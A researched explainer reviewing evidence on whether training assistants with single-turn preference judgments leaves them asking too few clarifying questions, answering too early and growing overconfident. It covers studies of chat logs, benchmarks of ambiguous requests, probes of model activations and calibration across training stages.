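# Whether single-turn preference training makes assistants poor at clarification and long conversations

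## What is single-turn preference training, and what is it said to do?

Single-turn preference training tunes an AI assistant by judging its replies one turn at a time. A rater, either a person or another AI model, reads a conversation up to some point, compares two or more candidate replies and picks the better one. Training then makes replies like the chosen one more likely. The rater never sees how the conversation would have continued. Most leading assistants since ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, have gone through some form of this training.

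Critics say an assistant scored one reply at a time learns, as a side effect, to give a complete answer immediately and to guess whatever the user left out, when a person in the same position would have asked. As a result, they say, it copes badly with tasks that users explain bit by bit.

### From pretrained model to assistant

A large language model is first trained to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text. The resulting base model does little but continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy. Getting it to answer takes further training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic recipe, which produced InstructGPT,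 the direct forerunner of ChatGPT.

They began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate examples. About 40 contractors wrote replies to some 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3, the base model, learned to produce similar replies.

Next, for each of 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's own replies from best to worst. As Lambert notes, people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a worse one than to write a good one, which is much of the reason for collecting such comparisons. The data are noisy, as the contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

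People cannot rate every reply that a model produces during training, so the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict what the contractors would prefer. It reads a prompt and a reply and puts out a single number. The usual link between those numbers and people's choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B)))

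Here x is everything that comes before the reply, A and B are the two candidates, r is the reward model's score, and exp is the exponential function, which turns any score into a positive number. The chance that a rater picks A is A's share of the total after exp is applied to both scores. This chance depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give A a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives it about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until it gives high probability to the choices that raters made. The formula includes the conversation so far and each reply, but not what the user writes next.

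In the last step, the assistant writes replies to a separate set of prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each reply, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the assistant to produce replies that score higher. A penalty keeps the assistant close to its SFT version, because the reward model's scores are unreliable for text unlike its training data.

A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the assistant can serve as its own. Under DPO the score of a reply y is

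β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

where π is the probability that the assistant now gives to the reply, π_ref is the probability it gave before preference training began, and β is a constant that controls how far the assistant may drift. (The full expression has one more term, but it is the same for both replies and cancels.) Putting this score into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a training rule that works straight from the pairs: raise the probability of the chosen reply, lower that of the rejected one, and push hardest on pairs that the assistant currently has the wrong way round. DPO is simpler and cheaper than the older recipe. For the question of clarification it changes nothing by itself, since the raters have still compared single replies.

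### One reply, however long the conversation

"Single-turn" means that the rater judges one assistant turn, though the prompt may contain a long conversation. In the standard procedure described in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024), annotators read the conversation so far and rank options for the assistant's next turn. According to Lambert, projects normally collect a preference only on the reply to the last message. Some collect one at every reply and continue the conversation from the preferred option, and engineers can then split the conversation into one training example per reply. Even then, raters judge each reply without seeing how the conversation continues.

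Ouyang and colleagues call their set-up a bandit environment, in which the assistant gets one prompt, gives one reply and receives one reward before the episode ends. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) instead generate two whole conversations and collect a preference between them, partly because a rater who sees only the assistant's question cannot tell what it would have led to.

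The single-turn procedure allows the assistant to ask questions. OpenAI's guidance to contractors for the final evaluations of InstructGPT listed asking for clarification as helpful when an instruction is too confusing. But the contractors had not written most of the prompts and had to infer what the user wanted, and OpenAI asked them to skip very unclear tasks.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers have relied on heavily since 2025, also usually trains a model one reply at a time. A program checks whether the answer to a maths problem is right or whether a piece of code passes its tests, and the result replaces the reward model's score. The model usually gets the whole problem at once and a score for one answer. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) describes most existing reinforcement learning methods for language models as single-turn.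 In the experiments in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025), a model tended to repeat its first answer in later turns after single-turn reinforcement learning, while a base model revised its answer from one turn to the next.

Some methods train on whole conversations, and the survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) presents them as a later extension of the single-turn ones. It is hard to tell from outside how widely commercial assistants use them, because, as Lambert points out, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude have not released full details of their training. Some recipes published in 2026 train nine or more specialist models and then merge their skills into one model. Single-turn preference training is one part of how assistants are trained, and perhaps a smaller part than in 2022.

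### Unclear requests and the questions that settle them

A request is ambiguous if it can be read in two or more ways that call for different answers. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a question about "football", which means one game to most Americans and another to most other people. GPT-4 and Gemini each assumed one meaning and answered. A request is underspecified if it leaves out a detail needed to fulfil it. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Book a reasonable flight". The wording is clear, but nobody can carry out the request properly without knowing the budget.

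Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, give underspecification an exact definition. They treat a task as a puzzle with unknowns, and call it underspecified when more than one answer still fits everything the user has said. The degree of underspecification is the number of further facts that would settle the answer in every case. Suppose someone is thinking of an animal that can swim, and it could be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Telling all four apart takes three facts: whether it has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers. (If it happens to be the shark, the gills alone will do.)

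Researchers do not always distinguish ambiguity from underspecification in the same way. According to *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* (2024), linguists also count every ambiguous sentence as underspecified, because some outside fact would decide between its readings. Not every missing detail calls for a question. Pu and colleagues deleted details from tasks that AI agents could otherwise complete. In some cases the agents reliably inferred what was missing. In others the deletion produced a different task that was still clear. For example, "Find me all users" is a good request even if it once specified an age range.

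An assistant asks a clarifying question to find out what the user meant, or to get a missing detail, before it answers. It asks a follow-up question to learn more once it has understood the message. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, take examples of both from conversations between people. In the clarifying example, a student explains being the leader of the class, something like a president or mayor, and the teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?" In the follow-up example, someone is sad because friends at work resent their leaving for a new job, and the listener asks, "Are you happy about the new position?" Shaikh and colleagues also pass on a quick test. If a question sounds awkward with "O.K." in front of it, it is probably a clarifying one.

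The test fits only a narrow sense of clarification, which is clearing up what someone has just said. "O.K., what's your budget?" sounds natural, yet it is the right question to ask for the flight booking, and Pu and colleagues treat it as clarification. Counts of clarifying questions from different papers may therefore not measure the same thing. Automatic counting also adds some error. When Shaikh and colleagues had GPT-4 label the questions without any examples, it scored only 0.40 out of 1 at identifying clarifying questions (on F1, a standard accuracy measure), and 0.85 once the prompt included examples.

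### Three claims inside the accusation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, make the accusation directly: rewarding a model for immediate, single replies reduces its incentive to seek clarification. Zhang and colleagues draw the same link but write only that they "speculate". In both papers the accusation is the motivation for a new training method, and comes before any experiment. It bundles together three claims that researchers can test separately:

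- Assistants ask too rarely.
- Assistants answer too early, before they have the details they need.
- Assistants do worse when information arrives over several messages than when it arrives all at once.

Judging whether assistants ask too few questions requires some idea of how many they should ask. Questions interrupt people and make them wait, and Pu and colleagues add that too many erode trust. A model over-asks when the answer is already clear or the question isn't worth the user's time. In their study, GPT-5.2 asked too much while the Gemini models asked too little, so the claim that assistants ask too rarely isn't true of every recent model.

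A maths problem in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) shows how an assistant can answer too early. The user asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that the goal is 60, and finally that 2 melt every 15 minutes. An assistant that answers just before the last message will say three hours. The right answer is five, because melting removes 8 of the 20 snowballs made each hour. The premature answer need not do lasting harm if the assistant drops it once the user mentions the melting.

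Laban and colleagues use such problems to test the claim about conversations with several messages. They give a model the complete instruction at once, then give it the same instruction in pieces, one per message, and compare the scores.

An assistant can fail on one of these counts and not on another. Huang and colleagues found that models recognised that something was missing and asked about it, but often stopped asking and answered before they had enough information. In Laban and colleagues' test, the simulated user keeps supplying information whether or not the assistant asks for it. An assistant could do well there by waiting and never asking anything, so a low score does not by itself show that it asked too few questions.

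All three claims could be true without preference training being the cause. The example replies used in SFT may already answer everything immediately, later training on automatically checked answers may cause the problems, or long exchanges may simply be harder to keep track of, whatever the training. Tests on a finished assistant cannot separate these possibilities, however badly it does. Comparing the same model before and after preference training comes closer, and Shaikh and colleagues attempted this. Another way to come closer is to compare two copies of a model that differ only in whether each reply was scored on its own or by the conversation that followed, which is roughly what Zhang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues set up.

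## How often do assistants ask questions, compared with people?

Chat assistants rarely ask questions. In real logs, they ask for clarification in about 2% of their turns, though people playing the assistant's part don't do so more often. Assistants and people differ more clearly in how often they ask follow-up questions. Some agents released since late 2025 ask far more often, while others never ask.

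### What users leave out

How much an assistant needs to ask depends on how much users leave unsaid. In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) had a language model judge whether 600 English requests from OpenAssistant, a public dataset of chatbot conversations, contained enough information. It put just over 23% in the worst category, requests that are hard to answer well without a missing fact. For example, one user asked for places to park near 72nd Street but didn't name the city. The figure is rough because the researchers had not checked the model's judgments against those of people.

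People leave things out even with the complete task in front of them. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had online workers answer multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning by chatting with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. The researchers disabled copy-and-paste, so workers had to type the question themselves. Only 34% of the conversations followed the pattern a standard benchmark assumes, in which the worker closely reproduces the question, the model answers, and the worker submits that answer. Workers must have passed on the whole question in at least that share of conversations, since some will have departed from the pattern only at a later step.

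In over 300 conversations, the worker submitted a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o, given the full text, had got right 50 times out of 50. In 69% of these, the worker's first message was not a close copy of the question. Often it was a related question that lacked something essential. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, a wrong one in 21%, and no clear answer in the rest. On high school maths, GPT-4o scored 85% alone and 70–73% when workers used it to answer the questions. The set-up is artificial, since the workers' only stake was ten cents per correct answer. People with a problem of their own may try harder, but they may not have it written out in front of them.

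*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) adds that people tend to leave out what seems obvious to them. If so, telling users to write better prompts will have a limited effect, because they may not realize something is missing until the assistant asks about it or gets it wrong.

### Ways to reply to an incomplete request

Suppose a user asks whether their outfit is right for tonight's event, and says nothing about the outfit or the event. Herlihy and colleagues distinguish five main ways to reply:

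- **Answering directly:** the assistant assumes a casual party, say, and approves.
- **Hedging:** it gives several answers, one for a wedding, one for a barbecue and so on.
- **Clarifying:** it asks up to three questions, chosen because they matter most.
- **Interrogating:** it asks more than three.
- **Refusing:** it declines to answer.

GPT-4, the leading model at the time, mostly answered directly even when a request lacked critical information, though it hedged and asked somewhat more as requests got vaguer. When Herlihy and colleagues told it to ask about any important factor the user hadn't specified, it overcorrected and tended to ask too many questions of users whose requests were vaguest.

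Laban and Hayashi sort replies in their simulated conversations into nearly the same types. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which covers deep research agents (tools that search at length and then write a report), uses a category missing from the list above, for replies in which the agent states its assumption and goes ahead. A user who reads "I've assumed you mean New York" can object, which is much harder when the agent doesn't state its assumption. Counting only questions would record both kinds of reply as failures to ask.

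### What the logs show

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed comparison, using three sets of English conversations. WildChat contains chats from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their logs. The second set comes from Bing Chat, Microsoft's assistant, which also ran on OpenAI's models. In MultiWOZ, both speakers are human, and one plays the assistant.

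GPT-4o-mini labelled each turn as, for example, a clarification, a follow-up or a correction. To check the labels, three of the researchers annotated 108 messages by hand. After discussion, their agreement was 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of their early disagreement was over whether a question was a clarification or a follow-up. GPT-4o-mini had an F1 score of 0.75 overall and 0.67 on clarifications when compared with their final labels, but the test contained only seven clarifications, so the 0.67 could easily be inaccurate.

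The paper's headline finding is that language models were three times less likely than humans to clarify and sixteen times less likely to follow up. Both ratios compare assistants with their own users. Users clarified in 6% of turns and assistants in 2%, and users made 15.6 times as many follow-ups. However, users and assistants have different jobs. A user who reads a story and asks "Can you make it longer?" is counted as following up, but nobody expects the assistant to ask that.

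A fairer comparison is with a person doing the assistant's job, and here the result for clarification largely disappears. The human assistants in MultiWOZ clarified in 2% of turns, the same as the language models. Follow-ups are another matter, as users in MultiWOZ made only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants did. So the evidence for a gap between human and AI assistants is mostly about follow-ups. Some of those, such as asking for a hotel guest's budget, would count as clarifying questions under a broader definition. The comparison is still loose. MultiWOZ users want things like hotels and trains, which an assistant can't book without certain details, while WildChat users want essays and code. Shaikh and colleagues themselves caution that differences between the datasets make direct comparison difficult. (*Grounding Gaps*, Shaikh's 2023 study with other colleagues, also found that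 models asked less than people.)

The AI assistants gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. Users corrected the assistant or rephrased a request in about 23% of their turns with AI assistants and about 7% with human ones. Some of these turns might have been unnecessary if the assistant had asked first, but it isn't possible to tell from the logs how many.

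Shaikh and colleagues then built a test, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat. They trained a model to predict from the opening message alone whether the user would later follow up, correct the assistant or clarify something, and kept messages where the prediction was confident and right. The assistant should ask a suitable question in response to those messages, and just answer a fourth group for which the model predicted none of the three. Seven assistant models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 23% on average. They did the right thing on 96% of the messages that needed no question and about 2% of the others. An assistant that never asked questions would score 24%, so the result mostly confirms that these models almost never asked them.

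It is less clear whether the assistants should have asked. RIFTS counts a request for a technical blog name of at most five characters as a message that calls for a question. The user did make a further request, but an assistant could reasonably suggest ten names and see which ones the user likes.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

No recent study repeats the comparison with human assistants, so there is no direct answer. The rates at which newer models ask questions vary enormously.

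Older models rarely asked for clarification when given plain factual questions. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 575 ambiguous questions, such as who played Annie, a part that different actresses took in 1982, 1999 and 2014. The models asked clarifying questions in at most about 5% of replies. However, they were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and older or smaller models, and the researchers had told them to answer directly, which does little to encourage questions. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) tested models on a game in which they had to identify a target and could ask for clarification. GPT-5-mini asked in 13% of rounds overall, rising from 6% in the easiest condition to 17% in the harder ones. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, asked in 24% of rounds, but only 42% of its questions were relevant to the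 task.

Agents carry out tasks over many steps by calling tools, such as a web search or a program that runs code, and developers can add a tool that sends the user a question and returns the reply. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave three models such a tool and ran each through 100 sessions of simulated office work with some information removed. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

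Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier. Its rate of asking questions doesn't establish that on its own, because every session was missing information, although agents could sometimes succeed without it. Pu and colleagues offer better evidence because they had a language model inspect the questions. Among runs that contained questions, they found over-asking in 38% of GPT-5.2's runs and under-asking in 31% of the Gemini models' runs.

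The newest figures come from *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personalities. On tasks that involve finding information, where users left out the most, GPT-6 Astra asked questions in 23.0% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%. Most of the questions were poor. Of the 609 asked by all models across the test, 24% concerned something the user had left out, 53% concerned something the user had already said, and the rest had nothing to do with the requirements. On the same tasks, four models did better in runs where they asked a question than in runs where they didn't, and five did worse. This was partly due to the simulated users. In one case, an agent asked which year was meant and all four users said 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024.

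The rates of 52% for GPT-5.2 and 23% for GPT-6 Astra come from different tasks and counting rules, so the fall between them should not be read as a trend. *AM-Bench* (2026), another test of agents on incomplete tasks, counts a request for permission as clarification, which Shaikh and colleagues' definition would exclude. The figures do show that a very low rate of asking is no longer universal. The choice of model also seems to matter a lot now, at least when the agent has an easy way to ask.

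### Products built to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

Relatively few of the assistant's stops were about unclear requests. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, it stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%), then to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%). Clarifying a vague or incomplete request accounted for 13% of stops, about the same as asking for passwords or other access (12%) and slightly more than seeking approval (11%). When users interrupted the assistant, 32% of the interruptions were to supply missing technical context or make corrections.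 A question from the assistant would presumably have helped in some of those cases, though a user may also interrupt to fix a plain mistake.

Anthropic says that it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. Product features such as Plan Mode may also lead Claude to ask more, so the data can't separate the effect of training from that of product design. Claude classified the sessions, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Nearly all the work was software engineering. Still, these sessions with real users are evidence that a commercial assistant can ask questions regularly, and ask more when the work is harder.

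### Why the human rate is an imperfect standard

People ask questions before they start partly because their work is slow. A designer who misunderstands a brief may lose a week, but a chatbot can produce a draft in seconds, and the draft may remind the user of what they forgot to mention.

A rough rule is to ask when the chance of a wrong guess, multiplied by the time it would waste, is greater than the time needed to answer the question. Suppose an assistant has a 30% chance of guessing wrong, a user needs 20 seconds to read and reject a bad draft, and answering a question takes 10 seconds. Guessing wastes 6 seconds on average, so the assistant should guess. If a bad guess wastes an hour of work, the average loss is 18 minutes and the assistant should ask. By this rule, a chatbot should often ask less than a person would, and an agent on a long task should ask more than a chatbot.

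Fast drafts still take the user time to read. Herlihy and colleagues found that when requests lacked critical information, GPT-4's direct answers were its longest replies, padded with explanations and extra recommendations, while its clarifying replies were the shortest. In their simulated film recommendations, asking first produced nothing useful in the first turn but better suggestions in the second, especially for the vaguest requests.

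An agent could ask questions as often as a person does and still ask them too late to help. Gulati and colleagues supplied missing information at fixed points during a run and measured the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded. On one set of tool-use tasks, learning the real goal 10% of the way through raised that chance from 40% to 78%. Learning it 30% of the way through raised the chance only to 50%, and by 70% it no longer helped. Supplying missing input data, such as which file to use, helped until about halfway. When the models chose when to ask, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through on average and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked at 50%, which is late to correct a misunderstanding about the goal.

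Users also differ in how much they want to be consulted, so a single target rate would not suit all of them. In *PersonaCUABench*, agents checked with simulated users in 78% of runs when the users asked to review an action before it happened, and in 16% when the users told the agent to go ahead.

Besides collecting information, a question and its answer give two people evidence that they understand each other. *Is That Clear?* (2026) raises the possibility that answering an assistant's questions makes users feel understood and therefore less inclined to check its output, even when the output is still wrong.

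## Do models notice that a request is ambiguous before they answer it?

Models often notice that a request is missing something and answer anyway, but how often varies widely between models. Among ten models from 2025 and earlier, the best recognised roughly half of ambiguous questions but asked for clarification on almost none of them. The worst could barely tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. Newer models rarely overlook missing information in a puzzle, but they often fail to work out what information they need.

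Suppose someone asks, "Who won the football final?" "Football" could mean either of two sports, and the question leaves out the competition and the year. A good assistant has to detect that the question is incomplete, work out what is missing, and decide whether to ask. It can do one of these and fail at another. An assistant might call the question ambiguous when asked directly whether it is, but name the winner of the last World Cup when given only the question. Or it might ask which sport the user means, and then name a winner without finding out the year.

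The older tests mostly examined whether models could detect ambiguity. AmbigQA (2020) found that over half of a large set of real search questions had several plausible answers, and supplied a clearer rewrite for each reading. AmbiEnt (2023) and DUST (2024) did similar work on single sentences. Su and Cardie summarize the results of both as showing that models often struggle when there is more than one reading. CLAMBER (2024) sorted ambiguous requests into types and tested whether models could both identify and clarify them.

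### Asking models directly

Su and Cardie had ten models answer questions from AmbigQA. They also asked the models whether each question was ambiguous, and gave them a list of possible sources of ambiguity. GPT-4.1 flagged 75.5% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but asked for clarification in only 0.3% of its answers. For GPT-4o the figures were 80.3% and 0.5%.

These figures overstate how well the models detected ambiguity, because the models also flagged many clear questions as ambiguous. GPT-4.1 flagged 52% of the questions that AmbigQA lists as having a single reading, and 52% of the rewrites meant to remove the ambiguity. Qwen2.5-14B flagged 70% of the ambiguous questions and 68% of the clear ones, so its flags barely distinguished the two. GPT-4 rarely flagged either kind, marking only 15% of the ambiguous questions and 6% of the clear ones.

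A standard correction for guessing gives a rough idea of how many ambiguous questions a model really recognised. Let H be the share of ambiguous questions that it flags and F the share of clear ones. If it also flags at rate F when it hasn't recognised any ambiguity, the share it recognises is

(H − F) / (1 − F)

This comes to 49% for GPT-4.1, 48% for GPT-4o, 35% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 5% for Qwen2.5-14B. On this estimate, when GPT-4.1 said nothing about an ambiguity, it had failed to notice it about half the time and had noticed but not acted on it the other half. Qwen2.5-14B mostly failed to notice. The estimate could be too low, since some of the "clear" questions may have a second reading that AmbigQA missed. It could also be too high, because asking a model whether a question is ambiguous makes it look for ambiguity it might otherwise have missed.

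Some models were less likely to treat a question as ambiguous when given relevant Wikipedia passages. With the passages, GPT-4o flagged 62% of the ambiguous questions, down from 80%, and 36% of the clear ones, down from 62%. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which asked for clarification more than any other model, did so half as often on ambiguous questions when it had the passages. Su and Cardie suspect that models take the passages as a sign that the question is answerable, without checking whether the passages support several answers. If so, assistants that search before replying may ask for clarification less often.

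### Knowing what to ask

A model can correctly identify a question as ambiguous but give the wrong reason. Su and Cardie used GPT-5 to classify the models' explanations and found that the models attributed ambiguity to shared names more often than people did, and to missing scope much less often. For example, "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" doesn't specify scope, so the answer could be a continent or a single battle.

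*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tested whether models could pick the right question from a list. In a simple example, Janet has some eggs and eats one, and the model has to say how many are left. The right question is how many she started with. OpenAI's o1-preview chose correctly in 91% of school maths problems, but in only 50% of logic puzzles and 42% of planning problems about stacking blocks. In the planning problems, models tended not to choose "not sure" even when it was on the list.

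Weak reasoning doesn't seem to explain the low scores on the logic puzzles. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking solved at least one completed version of every puzzle but picked the right question to ask for only 37% of them. Solving one version is a lenient test, since the answers are true or false and a lucky guess would pass. But Huang and colleagues extended the puzzles to leave out several facts, tested newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and also found that models answered correctly once they had all the facts.

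The newer models called an incomplete logic puzzle complete only 0.6% of the time. But every puzzle was incomplete, so a model that always reported missing information would have got a perfect score on this measure. When two facts were missing, the models underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. No model chose exactly the right set of facts in more than 40% of puzzles with two missing, or 20% of those with three. Telling the models how many facts to choose helped only a little.

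Huang and colleagues also examined the reasoning that models wrote before their first question. Recognising that the puzzle was incomplete was almost unrelated to success. Models did better when more of the facts they considered asking about were ones they needed. In the football example, writing "this question is ambiguous" would help a model little if its reasoning never mentioned the year.

### Reading a model's internal activity

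Asking a model whether a request is ambiguous changes its task. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) instead examined the internal activity of open-weight models as they processed ordinary requests.

Each layer of a model turns the prompt into long lists of numbers. Kamiński and colleagues recorded the numbers at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of these numbers and converts it into a probability that the request is unanswerable. They scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random unanswerable item above a random answerable one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

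The first experiments used single questions of three kinds: maths problems with a quantity missing, questions about a passage that lacks the answer, and questions that nobody can answer, such as whether people invented or discovered maths. Probes averaged 0.94 to 0.98 across the six models when tested on the same dataset they were trained on. They also carried over between the two maths datasets (0.77–0.97) and between the two passage datasets (0.77–0.90). A probe trained on questions that nobody can answer did little better than chance on one of the maths datasets. This might mean that models represent information the user left out differently from information nobody has, but the result changed when the researchers chose a different layer or removed vocabulary clues, so they don't draw a conclusion.

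For conversations, they built a benchmark in which the user gives one piece of the task per message, as in Laban and colleagues' test. It has 423 conversations about school maths, short Python functions and sentences written from data records. In one, a user has made six trays of 12 muffins, will donate a quarter of them, and wants to know how much money selling the rest at $2 each will raise. The task remains underspecified until the user has given all four facts.

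The researchers labelled 1,661 "turn-states" as underspecified or answerable. Each turn-state is the conversation up to and including one user message. In 21% of the conversations, the user gives everything essential before the last message, which prevents a classifier from succeeding just by assuming that only the last message completes the task. Eight of the researchers checked the conversations and found that many details marked as essential only confirmed what anyone would assume. They had another model correct the labels and dropped 81 of the original 504 conversations.

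Probes trained on single questions failed on conversations. At the middle and late layers, where they had worked best, they scored 0.20–0.55 in three of the four models tested. They classified the task as complete too early in 74–98% of conversations, typically by one or two messages. Probes at the first layer or two scored higher (0.77–0.85), partly because of surface features of the text.

Probes trained on the conversations themselves scored about 0.93, but so did a rule that used only how far through the conversation the message came. Among turn-states at the same message number, the probes scored 0.76–0.86, and a classifier that saw only the words in the user's messages scored about the same (0.79).

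The model's earlier replies also affect the signal. When Kamiński and colleagues removed them from the conversation, the single-question probe's best score on IBM's Granite model rose from 0.79 to 0.83. This effect is too small to explain why these probes failed at the later layers.

The team then used the probe to decide when a model should ask for clarification. Whenever the probe estimated the chance of underspecification at 50% or more, the team added a prompt instructing the model to ask one clarifying question, and a simulated user supplied the relevant fact. Between 74% and 88% of these interventions came when information was missing, compared with 54–58% when the timing was random. The share of conversations with a premature answer fell from 92–99% to 23–69%, depending on the model.

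Final answers improved much less. Success rose by about 8 percentage points for two models, fell by 7 for Qwen3.5 and didn't clearly change for the fourth. Perfect detection would have added at most another 8 points. The gains were small partly because models often corrected themselves. In the muffin conversation, Qwen3.5 answered $144 before hearing about the donation, then corrected this to $108. Restating all the user's messages just before the final answer worked better than the probe for two of the models, by 14 points each.

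A successful probe shows that an outside classifier, trained on labelled examples, can tell from a model's activity whether a request is ambiguous. It doesn't prove that the model uses that information when it writes a reply. To test that, researchers would have to change the activity and see whether the model asks for clarification more often, which Kamiński and colleagues planned but did not do. In conversations, the user's words alone predicted ambiguity about as well as the probe did, so the probe doesn't show that the model detects anything beyond the wording.

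### Does preference training make models overconfident?

A model that is too sure of its first answer has less reason to ask. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy: if a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers with 70% confidence, about 70 of them are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

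ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in band m and N is the total. A perfectly calibrated model scores zero.

Assistants are usually worse calibrated than the base models they come from. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open-weight models before and after the training that made them assistants. On multiple-choice questions, this training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and calibration error by 13.1. Putting the questions in chat format added another 2.7 points of error. The models were also 16 to 27 points more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it came from the user.

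That comparison doesn't separate the effects of preference training from those of SFT. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) separated them in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* by testing a Mistral base model, a version with SFT, and a version with SFT and DPO. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same thing, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

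Their theory predicts this. Pretraining and SFT penalise a model for assigning the wrong probabilities to text. If it is 70% confident on questions that it gets right 60% of the time, lowering its confidence reduces the penalty, so training tends to close the gap. Preference training has no such built-in correction. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) also found worse calibration after DPO than after SFT on the same data. However, its rejected replies were random wrong labels or blanks, so the result reflects DPO's training rule rather than human preferences.

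Reward models can add their own bias towards confident answers. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) compared scores for the same answers with high and low stated confidence, and all the reward models it tested tended to score the high-confidence versions higher.

Preference training is only one source of overconfidence. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, followed Tülu 3, a model whose developers published every stage of its training, through 22,267 factual questions. They counted the answers to which it gave at least 95% confidence:

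| Training stage | Confident wrong answers | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 4% |
| After SFT | 258 | 8% |
| After DPO | 621 | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 852 | 13% |

DPO accounts for just under half of the rise in confident errors. The share in the last column grows more slowly than the count because confident correct answers also became more common. The exact sizes of these changes are uncertain because the paper gives lower counts for the same base model in other comparisons.

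Whether reinforcement learning makes a model overconfident can depend on the reward. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), models rewarded only for correct answers became the most overconfident, while those also penalised when their confidence didn't match the outcome were well calibrated.

These studies marked answers against a fixed key, so they provide only indirect evidence about ambiguous requests. A base model asked many times who won the football final might name several teams, which would be a clue that the question has several readings. Training could remove that clue. In *The Alignment Paradox*, 68% of assistants' confident errors came back unchanged when the researchers sampled more answers. Answers to ambiguous questions may become repetitive in the same way, but that is a guess.

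A model can be perfectly calibrated about facts and still miss that a request is ambiguous. For example, it can be rightly certain who won the World Cup when the user meant the Super Bowl. Similarly, *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* found that removing details from a query made deep research agents' reports less useful but did not make their citations less accurate.

### Not noticing, or not asking?

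People also don't always ask about ambiguities. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examined conversations in which an "architect" tells a "builder" what to construct. Builders rarely asked about ambiguous phrases and usually acted on a guess. One didn't check what "the same thing" meant, and much of the work then had to be mirrored. So the lack of a question doesn't prove that a person or a model missed the ambiguity.

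Better evidence that models notice a problem but fail to act on it is that a simple instruction can change what they do. Kamiński and colleagues tested four models on single questions, scoring whether they declined the unanswerable ones and got the answerable ones right. Without special instructions, the models did the right thing 32–43% of the time. A one-line prompt telling them to abstain when they couldn't answer raised this to 58–66%, without any new training. This suggests the models already had much of the ability, though the prompt may also have made them look harder for gaps.

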